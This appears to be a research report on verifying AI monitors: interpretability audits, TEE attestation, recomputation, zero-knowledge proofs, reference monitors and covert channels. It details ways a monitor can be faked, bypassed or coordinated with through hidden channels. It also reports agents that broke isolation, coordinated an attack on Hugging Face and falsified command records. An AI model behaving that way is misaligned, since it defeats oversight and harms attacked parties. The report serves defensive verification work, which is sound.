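Most of the other tools mainly reflected what was in the input. Zhong and colleagues measured how much each tool's scores varied with the identity of a fact and with its role in the decision. For the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into likely output words, identity explained about 47% of the variation, and role added about 2%. For relevance patching, identity explained 3%, and role added more than 55%. With a tool like the logit lens, a verifier could learn that a network has registered a dangerous action, but not whether the danger affects what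 the network does.

### How planting a trait changes the result

AuditBench and Pando planted their secrets by giving a finished model extra training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested whether that matters in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They gave each of 61 small models one of three harmless traits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

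Models that behaved alike could still differ greatly in how easy their internals were to read. One tool, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It revealed the trait in 41.1% of tests on average. When the researchers built the trait into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise in practice, the figure was 10.8%. For 96 further models that learned a trait from another model's answers, the average was 16.3%.

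No training method consistently produced the traits that were easiest to find. The ranking of methods varied with the trait, the tool and the base model, though traits built into the original training were usually among the hardest to find. Adding unrelated training data made detection harder in some cases and easier in others. The order of the training data made little difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the results.

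In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a trait can damage the model, which is another reason for caution. The 80 Pando models they examined, which had learned no explanation, kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for general conversation. Their written reasoning also differed noticeably from the original's, and some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Pando's test of explanations may therefore have been harder on these models than it would be on undamaged ones.

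Wang and colleagues retrained the same 80 models with a less damaging method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore fail on a model organism because the model is damaged.

The pattern didn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained models with biases in medical decisions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A white-box tool revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that damage alone causes the differences.

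Developers can train models in ways that make internal detectors less useful. A detector's score on someone else's test models is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work on a prover's system.

### Structure that nobody planted

A network trained for results might develop a separate part that checks its plans, creating an internal division that nobody intended. Audits of planted traits probably overstate how well a verifier could find such a part. Szablewski and colleagues expect traits that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, although they tested only one of the later stages. Their best results also came from comparing a model with a version from before the trait was added. If a division formed gradually, there may be no clear point before it to use for comparison, even if the company lets the verifier see saved versions of the model.

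Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that no one had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd answers in a large set of conversations and edited the prompts to learn what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

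The researchers then showed a second AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to three tools for reading activations didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted traits. This held for predictors from three companies, and also after another AI searched overnight for better ways to use the tools. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal relation for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

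With a monitor, the verifier most needs to know about that link. The experiment let the AI read activations but not change them, so it isn't evidence against ablation or swaps. Verifiers who suspect a division that arose on its own should therefore use readings to choose where to look and interventions to decide whether the division is real.

### A benchmark for subordinate monitors

All these audits test for hidden behaviour or its causes, and none tests for a monitor that the planner can secretly overrule. An auditor can see a model flatter users in ordinary conversations, but a subordinate monitor may look genuine until a serious conflict arises. It might not leave the traces in text that helped the black-box tools in AuditBench.

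A benchmark for this problem would need groups of systems that block ordinary violations equally often but differ internally. In each group, one system would have a genuine monitor, another would have one that is only for show, and another would have one that the planner can suppress when the stakes are high. Some systems should have monitors that fail by accident, so that auditors can't score well by calling every fault deception. Testing auditors on the genuine monitors would also give a false-alarm rate, which AuditBench lacks.

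The builders should make each type with several training methods and check that the models remain generally capable. Otherwise auditors might learn to recognise a training method or a damaged model instead of a staged monitor. The builders wouldn't tell auditors which type they had, and would compare their results with those of a black-box audit of the same length. In some rounds a prover would also give auditors a diagram and a map, both of which might be false, so that the builders could measure how easily a persuasive explanation misleads an auditor.

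The builders would know what the planner wants, so they could create the serious conflict and confirm that each monitor works or fails as intended. The same check would be harder for divisions that arose on their own, because nobody would have specified the right answer in advance.

Some rounds should also give the audit to an investigator weaker than the system it examines. All five studies that scored audits or tools used AI investigators almost certainly more capable than the models they examined. Pando, for example, used GPT-5.1 to study a model with about two billion parameters. The five studies are therefore weak evidence of how well people could audit a system that understands its own structure better than they do.

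## Proof of what is running

A monitor might pass every test in the earlier sections and still not be the one the company runs. The company could have replaced it with a cheaper one, switched it off to make the product faster, or deployed an old version by mistake. Outsiders would see no difference until a serious conflict arose.

To check that the running monitor is the one that was tested, a verifier can ask for a statement signed by the chip that loaded the program. The verifier can also repeat some of the company's computations and compare the results, or demand a mathematical proof that a particular network produced a particular answer. These methods don't require understanding the network, so they should be more reliable than behavioural tests when the system is more capable than its examiners.

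### How a chip attests to a program

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. Phones use TEEs to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company.

It also relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a public formula produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

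An attestation then takes five steps:

1. The operator loads a program into the TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. The result is called the measurement.
3. The running program asks for an attestation document. The TEE writes the measurement into it, adds any short piece of data that the program supplies, and signs it with a secret key that should never leave the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature. A certificate vouches that the key belongs to a genuine TEE, another certificate vouches for the first, and the chain ends with the company that made the chip or runs the cloud service, such as Intel or Amazon.
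5. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash of the program it expected.

If the signature is wrong, someone forged or altered the document. If the signature is right but the measurement differs from the reference, a genuine TEE ran a different program.

The document should also be fresh, or the company could keep presenting one from a day when the monitor was on. The verifier can prevent this by sending a random number that the program must include in the signed data.

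### Attesting to a monitor

In the example from the first section, a gateway releases an action only if the monitor approves it. An attestation of this setup should cover the gateway's code, the monitor's code and weights, and any rules or settings that affect the verdict. The hardware hashes only what the operator loads at the start, so the attestation can easily miss something. If the monitor reads its rules from a separate file every morning, the company can rewrite the rules without changing the measurement. A well-designed program would also hash that file and include the hash in the signed data.

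The verifier also needs a reference value from someone other than the company. If the monitor is open source, the verifier can build the program and hash it. If it is secret, an evaluator with white-box access could hash the version it tested and publish the hash. A match with a reference supplied by the company would show only that the company is running the program it chose, and that program might approve everything.

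Every update changes the hash, so a company that retrains its monitor each month needs a new reference hash each month. The hash also doesn't show how large the change was. This is inconvenient, but it supports persistence, because neither the company nor the agent can secretly alter the monitor's weights while outsiders keep checking its hash.

A measurement shows that the monitor was present, but not that it judged a particular payment. To connect the two, the gateway can hash the request and the response together and include the result in the signed document:

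d = Hash(x, r)

x is the request and r is the response. The verifier has read the gateway's code and knows that the gateway reaches this step only after the monitor approves. A valid document containing the right d is therefore evidence that the monitor examined and approved this action.

An action without a document could have come by any route. If a bank refused payment orders that lacked valid documents, the proof would help enforce the veto.

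### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions, much as a monitor does. The system is meant to protect users from developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip or quietly change it.

The public guardrail is part of a wrapper program, which the TEE loads and hashes first. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input, so its private instructions don't have to appear in the public code. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail and can obtain a new attestation for each request. Users can check an attestation without contacting the developer.

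Jin and colleagues ran their tests with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web.

The researchers simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. This is good evidence that they assembled the system correctly, but hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. The simulations didn't include an attack on the TEE or an attempt to fool the guardrail.

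The protection made responses and guardrail checks about 25% to 38% slower. A Loki check, for example, took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times the price of an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because an enclave has to hold the whole guardrail program in memory.

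The guardrail, Llama Guard, was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. On a set of real user messages, 41% of its alarms were false, and it caught 54% of the unsafe items. The other 46% would have passed with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety.

Users need the guardrail's published code to compute the reference value, but a malicious developer can practise against that code until something harmful gets through. The researchers suggest that users insist on guardrails that the wider community has tested and regards as best practice.

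The agent also puts the guardrail at risk, because it runs in the same enclave and the measurement doesn't cover it. If it can execute commands there, it might bypass the guardrail while the measurement stays correct. The proposed remedy is to let developers add only text instructions, not code, and to fix every vulnerability in the wrapper. Fixing them all would be hard if the agent is better at finding vulnerabilities than the people who wrote the wrapper.

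In the prototype, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the enclave queried over the internet. The hash therefore covered the code that sent the requests but not the weights that produced the verdicts. This gap matters especially when the monitor is itself a model. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but users must still decide whether to trust that service. To tie a verdict to particular weights, a developer would have to run the model in an attested enclave too.

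How much a valid attestation should raise a verifier's confidence depends on how the company would stage a division. A company that never runs its monitor will almost never produce a valid document, so attestation is strong evidence against this kind of staging. It is weak evidence against staging in which the planner can overrule the monitor inside the attested program, because the company will then produce a valid document every time. Suppose the verifier thinks the monitor would never run in nine in ten staged divisions. The likelihood ratio is then about 10, and confidence that the division is genuine rises from 50% to 91%. If the monitor would never run in only one in ten, the ratio is 1.1 and confidence rises to 53%.

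### Attesting to tests and training

A verifier can also run the test inside a TEE, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits*. The company uploads its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a document that links the hashes of the model, program and questions to the score. This document goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, the TEE confirms that the loaded model's hash matches the one in the log and signs another document linking the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

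If the test consisted of planted violations, each of the monitor's later verdicts would come with evidence that it was produced by the same weights that earned a known score on the test. The company couldn't train the monitor on the violations in advance, because it never sees them. The check would also detect if an employee accidentally deployed the wrong version. It wouldn't detect a monitor that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the hash is the same whether or not the monitor is being tested.

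The prototype was slow because its enclave had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with its weights rounded to 4 bits each to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. An ordinary processor with no enclave cost $2.61, so doing without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The researchers expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

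Their TEE can also attest that a rounded model came from a particular original, but the two can still behave differently. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original, although the rounded model also had less room for text. A verifier should therefore test the version the company will run.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended attestation to a GPU. They combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which has its own protected mode. The GPU signs a statement about its firmware and settings, and that statement becomes part of the processor's evidence. They report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations.

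Their system also covers some of the steps that produce a model, such as further training on a chosen dataset. Datasets are often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where a dishonest operator could alter them. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it and combine the results in a way that doesn't depend on the order, so the same records always give the same final value.

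Attestations of training data could help a verifier judge whether a monitor is independent of the agent. If they show that both learned from a dataset with the same hash, the two probably share some weaknesses. Different hashes are much weaker evidence of independence, because changing a single record changes the hash. The verifier would learn more from attested statistics about the two datasets, which the system can also provide.

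### Running the computation again

Recomputation needs no special hardware at the company. The company keeps records of its model's inputs and outputs. The verifier chooses some of these records and runs the claimed model on the same inputs. The verifier, or someone both sides trust, therefore needs a copy of the weights.

Rerunning a model on the same input often gives a different result, even when nobody has tampered with anything, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000, rounding removes each 4 and the answer is 1000. If it adds the fours first, the answer is 1010. A GPU performs huge numbers of these additions, and changes in its workload can change their order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which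 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs.

Their method measures whether a difference is too large to be rounding. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common procedure, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the company and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the verifier calculates

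gap = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T × gₚ)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice of token. The token the verifier would have picked is marked v, and the one the prover reported is marked p. Rounding usually produces small gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

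Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected rounding of the weights to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder change, which rounded only the model's stored working data to 8 bits. Detection was harder when the honest runs came from several types of hardware, because those runs differed more from one another. In the largest model, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the gaps worked better.

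In a second version, the company stores a compressed record of the model's activations for the verifier to compare. This version needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit rounding, but it doesn't show that the model chose the tokens. A company could write "approve" itself, run that text through the monitor, and record activations that match perfectly. This would be a serious weakness for a monitor whose entire output may be one word. With the shared seed, a forged "approve" would leave a large gap if the monitor strongly preferred to object.

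Any tolerance for rounding leaves room to hide something, such as a secret message in the choice between two nearly equal tokens. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. He found that repeated runs matched in every bit when five things stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among GPUs
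- the software versions
- the batch size, or number of requests the GPU processed together at each step

The exception was software that uses atomic additions, which a GPU performs in whatever order the numbers arrive. He found them only in some methods for running models with heavily rounded weights.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on ordinary processors. For one of the two main kinds of component in a small language model, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared.

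Random checks follow the same arithmetic as planted violations. If 0.1% of a company's records are false and the verifier recomputes 3,200 randomly chosen records, the chance of catching at least one false record is about 96%. Cankaya estimates that checking that many records a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many if the verifier also imitates the rounding.

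Random sampling is poorly suited to detecting a staged division, because a single false verdict may be enough. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 samples have only a 0.3% chance of including it. The verifier should therefore recompute every verdict on the most dangerous actions and sample the rest. This works only if the verifier can tell which actions are dangerous and the company recorded them all.

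Batch size can also help reveal hidden work. If a company secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding of the other outputs often changes. But some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped mattering when a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some software deliberately makes outputs independent of batch size, which would remove this clue.

Cankaya's experiments ran finished models on NVIDIA chips and did not cover training, where atomic additions are more common. The imitation program handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but most frontier models are mixtures of experts.

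### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a value that works like a hash and ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produce that output from that input. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip, because the guarantee rests on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve.

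*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides a language model into layers and proves each layer's computation separately. A chain of hashes links the proofs, so the output of one layer has to be the input of the next. The proofs for 12 layers take up about 83 kilobytes. Wang calculates that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

Producing the proofs is slow. On one processor, proving a single layer of a very small network, with 128 numbers per token, took 94 seconds. At twice that width, the calculation for a whole layer ran out of memory. Wang projects about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, or two minutes on 12 GPUs, but has not measured either. The proof also applies to a slightly simplified model, in which tables of rounded values replace some functions. The effect on the model's predictions was too small to measure.

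Such a proof does not show how the company trained the model or whether the input misled it. If an agent persuades a monitor to approve a theft, the company can still honestly prove that the monitor approved it.

Much faster proofs are possible if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the company commit to every activation from a run. The verifier picks a random output neuron and checks that

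aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ × aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, the aᵢ are the activations feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the connecting weights, and φ is the function the neuron applies to the weighted sum. The verifier then picks one of the neurons feeding into this one, repeats the check, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated neurons would work less well, because two models may differ visibly only in their later layers.

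This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check always distinguished models that behaved very differently. Several attempts to forge a convincing set of activations failed, though a cleverer attack might succeed. The formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a substantially different model, so the check might miss the switch if a company retrained its monitor to approve one rare kind of action and left it otherwise almost unchanged. The check also reveals some of the model's weights and activations, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

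Anchuri and colleagues offer another protocol for cases where two competing servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the protocol repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, which the verifier then checks.

A third system, *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), proves only a model's score on a test, although its full title includes "proof of training". The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model refuses dangerous requests. The company commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. It then proves the score without showing the weights.

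The main operations in such a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The researchers timed these operations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. Verification took less than half a second. Proving every step of training would take far longer. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier.

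A verifier could use this method to score a secret monitor on planted violations. The score would not show which data the monitor learned from or whether the company later deployed it. To confirm deployment, the verifier would need an attestation or a proof of inference tied to the same commitment.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Cost | What the verifier must trust | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
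| Attestation | 25–38% slower in one test; under 11% overhead for common operations in another | The chip maker or cloud provider, and the physical security of the machine | A program with this hash ran and produced this output |
| Recomputation | Little for the company; the verifier reruns a sample | The verifier's own copy of the model, and the completeness of the company's records | The sampled outputs match the claimed model, exactly or within a tolerance |
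| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes for small models | Standard cryptographic assumptions and a correct proof program | The committed weights gave this output or test score |

A company can combine these methods. It might attest every action, let a verifier recompute the most dangerous ones, and reserve zero-knowledge proofs for a few cases where it can't share the weights and the verifier won't trust the hardware. If an attestation is valid but recomputation gives a different verdict, either someone has broken the hardware or the company's records are wrong.

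With any of these methods, the verifier learns which weights are running but not what they do. Audits of the network's internals address that second question.

### Computation that nobody declares

A company could run an attested agent with an attested monitor for its customers while running the same agent without a monitor in another building. Every attestation from the first system would be valid, but wouldn't reveal the other system. Recomputation and cryptographic proofs have the same gap, because they check only the outputs the company chooses to present.

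Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain relied on companies' own reports of how much computing they had used. None of the three had an independent technical way to confirm that a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. (The American reporting rules ended in January 2025.)

Training a large model draws a lot of power for a long time. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and power use alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation. A hidden copy of a finished agent would probably be harder to find, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

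A verifier can limit what a hidden copy of the agent can do by controlling access to what the agent needs in the outside world. If banks and customers accept only attested actions, a hidden copy can't make payments through them. It could still write code, plan or search for vulnerabilities unobserved.

### Trusting the hardware

Anyone who steals a TEE's signing key can sign a false measurement, and every certificate will still pass verification. In 2025, researchers with physical access to machines extracted the secrets that TEEs use for attestation. Ansari lists repeated earlier attacks on SGX, one of Intel's older TEEs, including some that observed side effects of a computation or caused faults in it.

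An AI company that has to prove something about its own monitor is the party under suspicion, unlike the usual cloud customer, who worries about a host it doesn't trust. If the company owns the data centre, it can open the machines. Proof-of-Guardrail avoids much of this problem because its developers rent machines from Amazon and never touch them, but users must trust Amazon. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, so a verifier who relies on their system needs separate assurance that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

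Using chips from several makers would help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different types of TEE, so that each outsider can rely on the one it trusts. But every TEE would then hold the company's model and the auditor's questions, so a single broken one could leak both.

### How ready the methods are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models while they run. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial products. Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and attesting to it was rated "near-term" (about two to three years away). The hardware exists, but none of the four large providers Ansari reviewed offered such attestation through the service customers use to access its models. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates for each output needed roughly five to ten years of research.

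These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five.

The ratings also measure only whether the technology exists. Ansari separately assessed whether it would withstand attacks by opponents of different abilities and in different roles. Most of the methods need a cooperative operator, and he rated none of them adequate against a highly capable operator with the resources of a state. This is discouraging for detecting staged divisions, because the operator is usually the prover.

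His earlier taxonomy, from April 2026, was more cautious about TEEs because it judged them by a stricter standard. It rated attestation of work on AI chips as needing research before governments could rely on it, especially for training. One reason was that the protected mode of the GPUs he reviewed didn't cover jobs spread over several GPUs, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA had said it would add this coverage in a later generation. The taxonomy also rated proofs of how a company trained a model as needing research.

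Physical inspection was the only verification method in that taxonomy that was ready to use. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces, the standard nuclear inspectors work to. An inspector who found a machine's seals broken would know to distrust its attestations, even without knowing what anyone had done to it.

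## Whether the parts are isolated and the veto cannot be bypassed

A company may run exactly the agent and monitor it declared, with valid attestations for both, and still leave the agent a way to act without the monitor's approval. If the two are separate programs, a verifier can look for a bypass by studying the boundary between them and everything that crosses it, without understanding either program. Computer scientists have worked on such boundaries since the early 1970s, when people who didn't trust each other began to share large computers.

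### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same machines, for users with different security clearances. One of those users might be hostile and write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the request against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that makes this check:

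- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Two of these match properties of a genuine division. An agent can't get around a check that the system always invokes, and a tamper-proof check stays in place. Small size only helps people verify the check, since nobody could be sure that a huge one worked, even if it worked perfectly. The list omits independent judgement because a reference monitor only looks up permissions, whereas an AI monitor has to decide whether an action is dangerous.

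A neural network with billions of weights fails the size requirement. The company can still meet all three requirements if its gateway is a short program. The gateway is then the reference monitor, and the network only supplies the answer that the gateway enforces.

Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system read and wrote files for the program with that limit suspended, so the system didn't always invoke the check. The operating system couldn't serve as the check, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and people had already broken into it several times. An agent could bypass an AI system's check in the same way if it could get a trusted program, such as a backup service, to do something the gateway would block.

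The Air Force could also hire "tiger teams" to attack a system and report the flaws they found. Anderson argued that if a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so much on the team's skill. That is a little too strict, since a good team's failure is some evidence of security, but it is weak evidence if the agent is better at finding flaws than the team.

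### When one part cannot affect another

A list of permissions controls which files and devices a program may use, but information can also cross a boundary in ways the list doesn't mention. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition that covers these too. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. In the notation of Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, slightly simplified, group G doesn't interfere with group H if, for every sequence of commands w,

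View(H, w) = View(H, P(w))

Here View(H, w) is what H sees when the system carries out the sequence of commands w, and P(w) is w with all of G's commands deleted.

Suppose an agent and a monitor share a computer with a 10-gigabyte disk, and neither can read the other's files. The agent saves a 3-gigabyte file, and the monitor then checks the free space and finds 7 gigabytes. If we delete the agent's command and run the sequence again, the monitor finds 10. The two results differ, so the agent interferes with the monitor. The agent could use this to send the monitor a number by choosing the size of the file.

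Now suppose each program has a fixed 5 gigabytes and can ask only about its own share. The monitor's answer is 5 with or without the agent's command, so this sequence passes. For the whole system to pass, the same must hold for every possible sequence.

Watching the system run can't establish noninterference. That requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent's commands, and a single run shows only what happened. The Purdue lecture notes therefore conclude that a program which watches another and stops illegal actions can't enforce noninterference. Establishing it requires analysing the code. The earlier behavioural test, which gives the agent and the monitor different secrets, compares only a few of the possible runs.

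Complete noninterference would also make the monitor useless, because it has to read the agent's plans. The company needs a weaker property, that the agent can affect the outside world only through the monitor. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a definition that fits. With an arrow for "may affect directly", the policy is

agent → monitor → outside world

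with no arrow from the agent to the outside world. An action by the agent may then change what happens outside only if the monitor acts in between.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The text of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a separate bypass because the network has to read it. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. For example, a sender could hide information in the address and the device would still satisfy the policy. An AI system could likewise satisfy the policy even if its monitor approved everything.

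Definitions and proofs in this field have been wrong before. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to define policies of this kind was incorrect, as they later recognised. Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition, but Rushby argues that their theorem for verifying it was also incorrect. He had a computer check his own version, and a verifier should ask any company that offers a proof to do the same.

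### Covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can use someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson lists several ways for the program to leak data. It can write a file that its owner reads later, or encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the pattern in the machine's speed. Lampson called paths like the last one, which nobody intended to carry information, "covert channels". Later writers also use the term for storage that the designers overlooked, such as the free space on a shared disk.

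A program that called no other program couldn't leak information, but Lampson considered this rule impractical because even routine help from the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed instead that the customer control everything the program contributes to any channel that could carry a signal. For instance, the customer could fix the bill in advance, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until the load matched a set pattern. This requires finding all the channels first, and Lampson doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to do that in a system of even moderate complexity.

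According to Purdue University lecture notes on a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner found that the storage and billing channels could be closed with few drawbacks, but that closing covert channels would slow the computer unreasonably. Preventing programs from signalling through timing would require giving each one a clock that depended only on its own activity, and even then users could look at a clock on the wall.

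Lampson's less demanding suggestion is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A limit of one bit per second still allows 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, which is enough for roughly 1,800 English words. Whether such a limit is strict enough depends on what the agent would send.

| What crosses the boundary | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|
| A signal to approve the next action | 1 second |
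| A 128-bit secret key | About 2 minutes |
| A message of 1,800 words | 1 day |
| A 100-gigabyte file of model weights | About 25,000 years |

The limit would therefore protect very well against the theft of a model but do almost nothing to stop an agent and a monitor from coordinating.

Noise slows a channel without closing it. If each signal has two possible values and arrives wrong with probability e, the channel can carry at most

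C = 1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂ (1 − e)

bits per signal. If 40% of signals arrive wrong, C is about 0.029. At ten signals a second, that still allows about 25,000 bits a day, or 3 kilobytes.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a far larger channel than these. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the OpenAI agents behind it during six days at the company's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

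OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and in roughly five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The agents also worked together. One assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones none of them could have reached alone. A verifier who had counted 1,200 separate agents would have greatly overestimated the number of independent parts.

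The investigators acknowledge that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, that their data missed a small part of the communication, and that OpenAI could redact the report. These limits might change some of the counts, but they hardly affect the main finding, because the investigators had the actual messages.

The incident shows that a company can be wrong when it says its programs are isolated, even if it has strong reasons to want them isolated. One case doesn't show how often this happens. But a company that sincerely believes its programs are isolated will say so whether or not it is right, so its statement is almost no evidence that they are.

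The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by accident. If all the tasks had been possible, the agents might never have used the channel, and a verifier might have concluded that no channel existed. A test of isolation should therefore give the separate parts a strong reason to communicate.

Verification should also rely on records that the agents can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

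### The proof for seL4

A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence of commands, which no test can. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), report such a proof for the seL4 kernel, the core program of an operating system, which shares a computer's memory and processor among all other programs. seL4 has 8,830 lines of C code.

The operator divides the programs into partitions and sets a policy for which partitions may send information to which. The researchers proved that the programs in one partition can't learn the contents of another unless the policy allows it. They assumed that every program in every partition was malicious, that the programs worked together, and that the attacker knew all the kernel's code.

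The proof has two main steps. Earlier work had shown that the C code does only what a simpler, formal description of the kernel permits:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours in the description

Murray and colleagues then proved a form of noninterference for the description and showed that it also holds for the code. The proof carries over only if the description leaves open no choices that other programs could notice. If the description allowed either of two answers, the code could choose one based on a secret and still match the description. Removing such choices took almost half the work.

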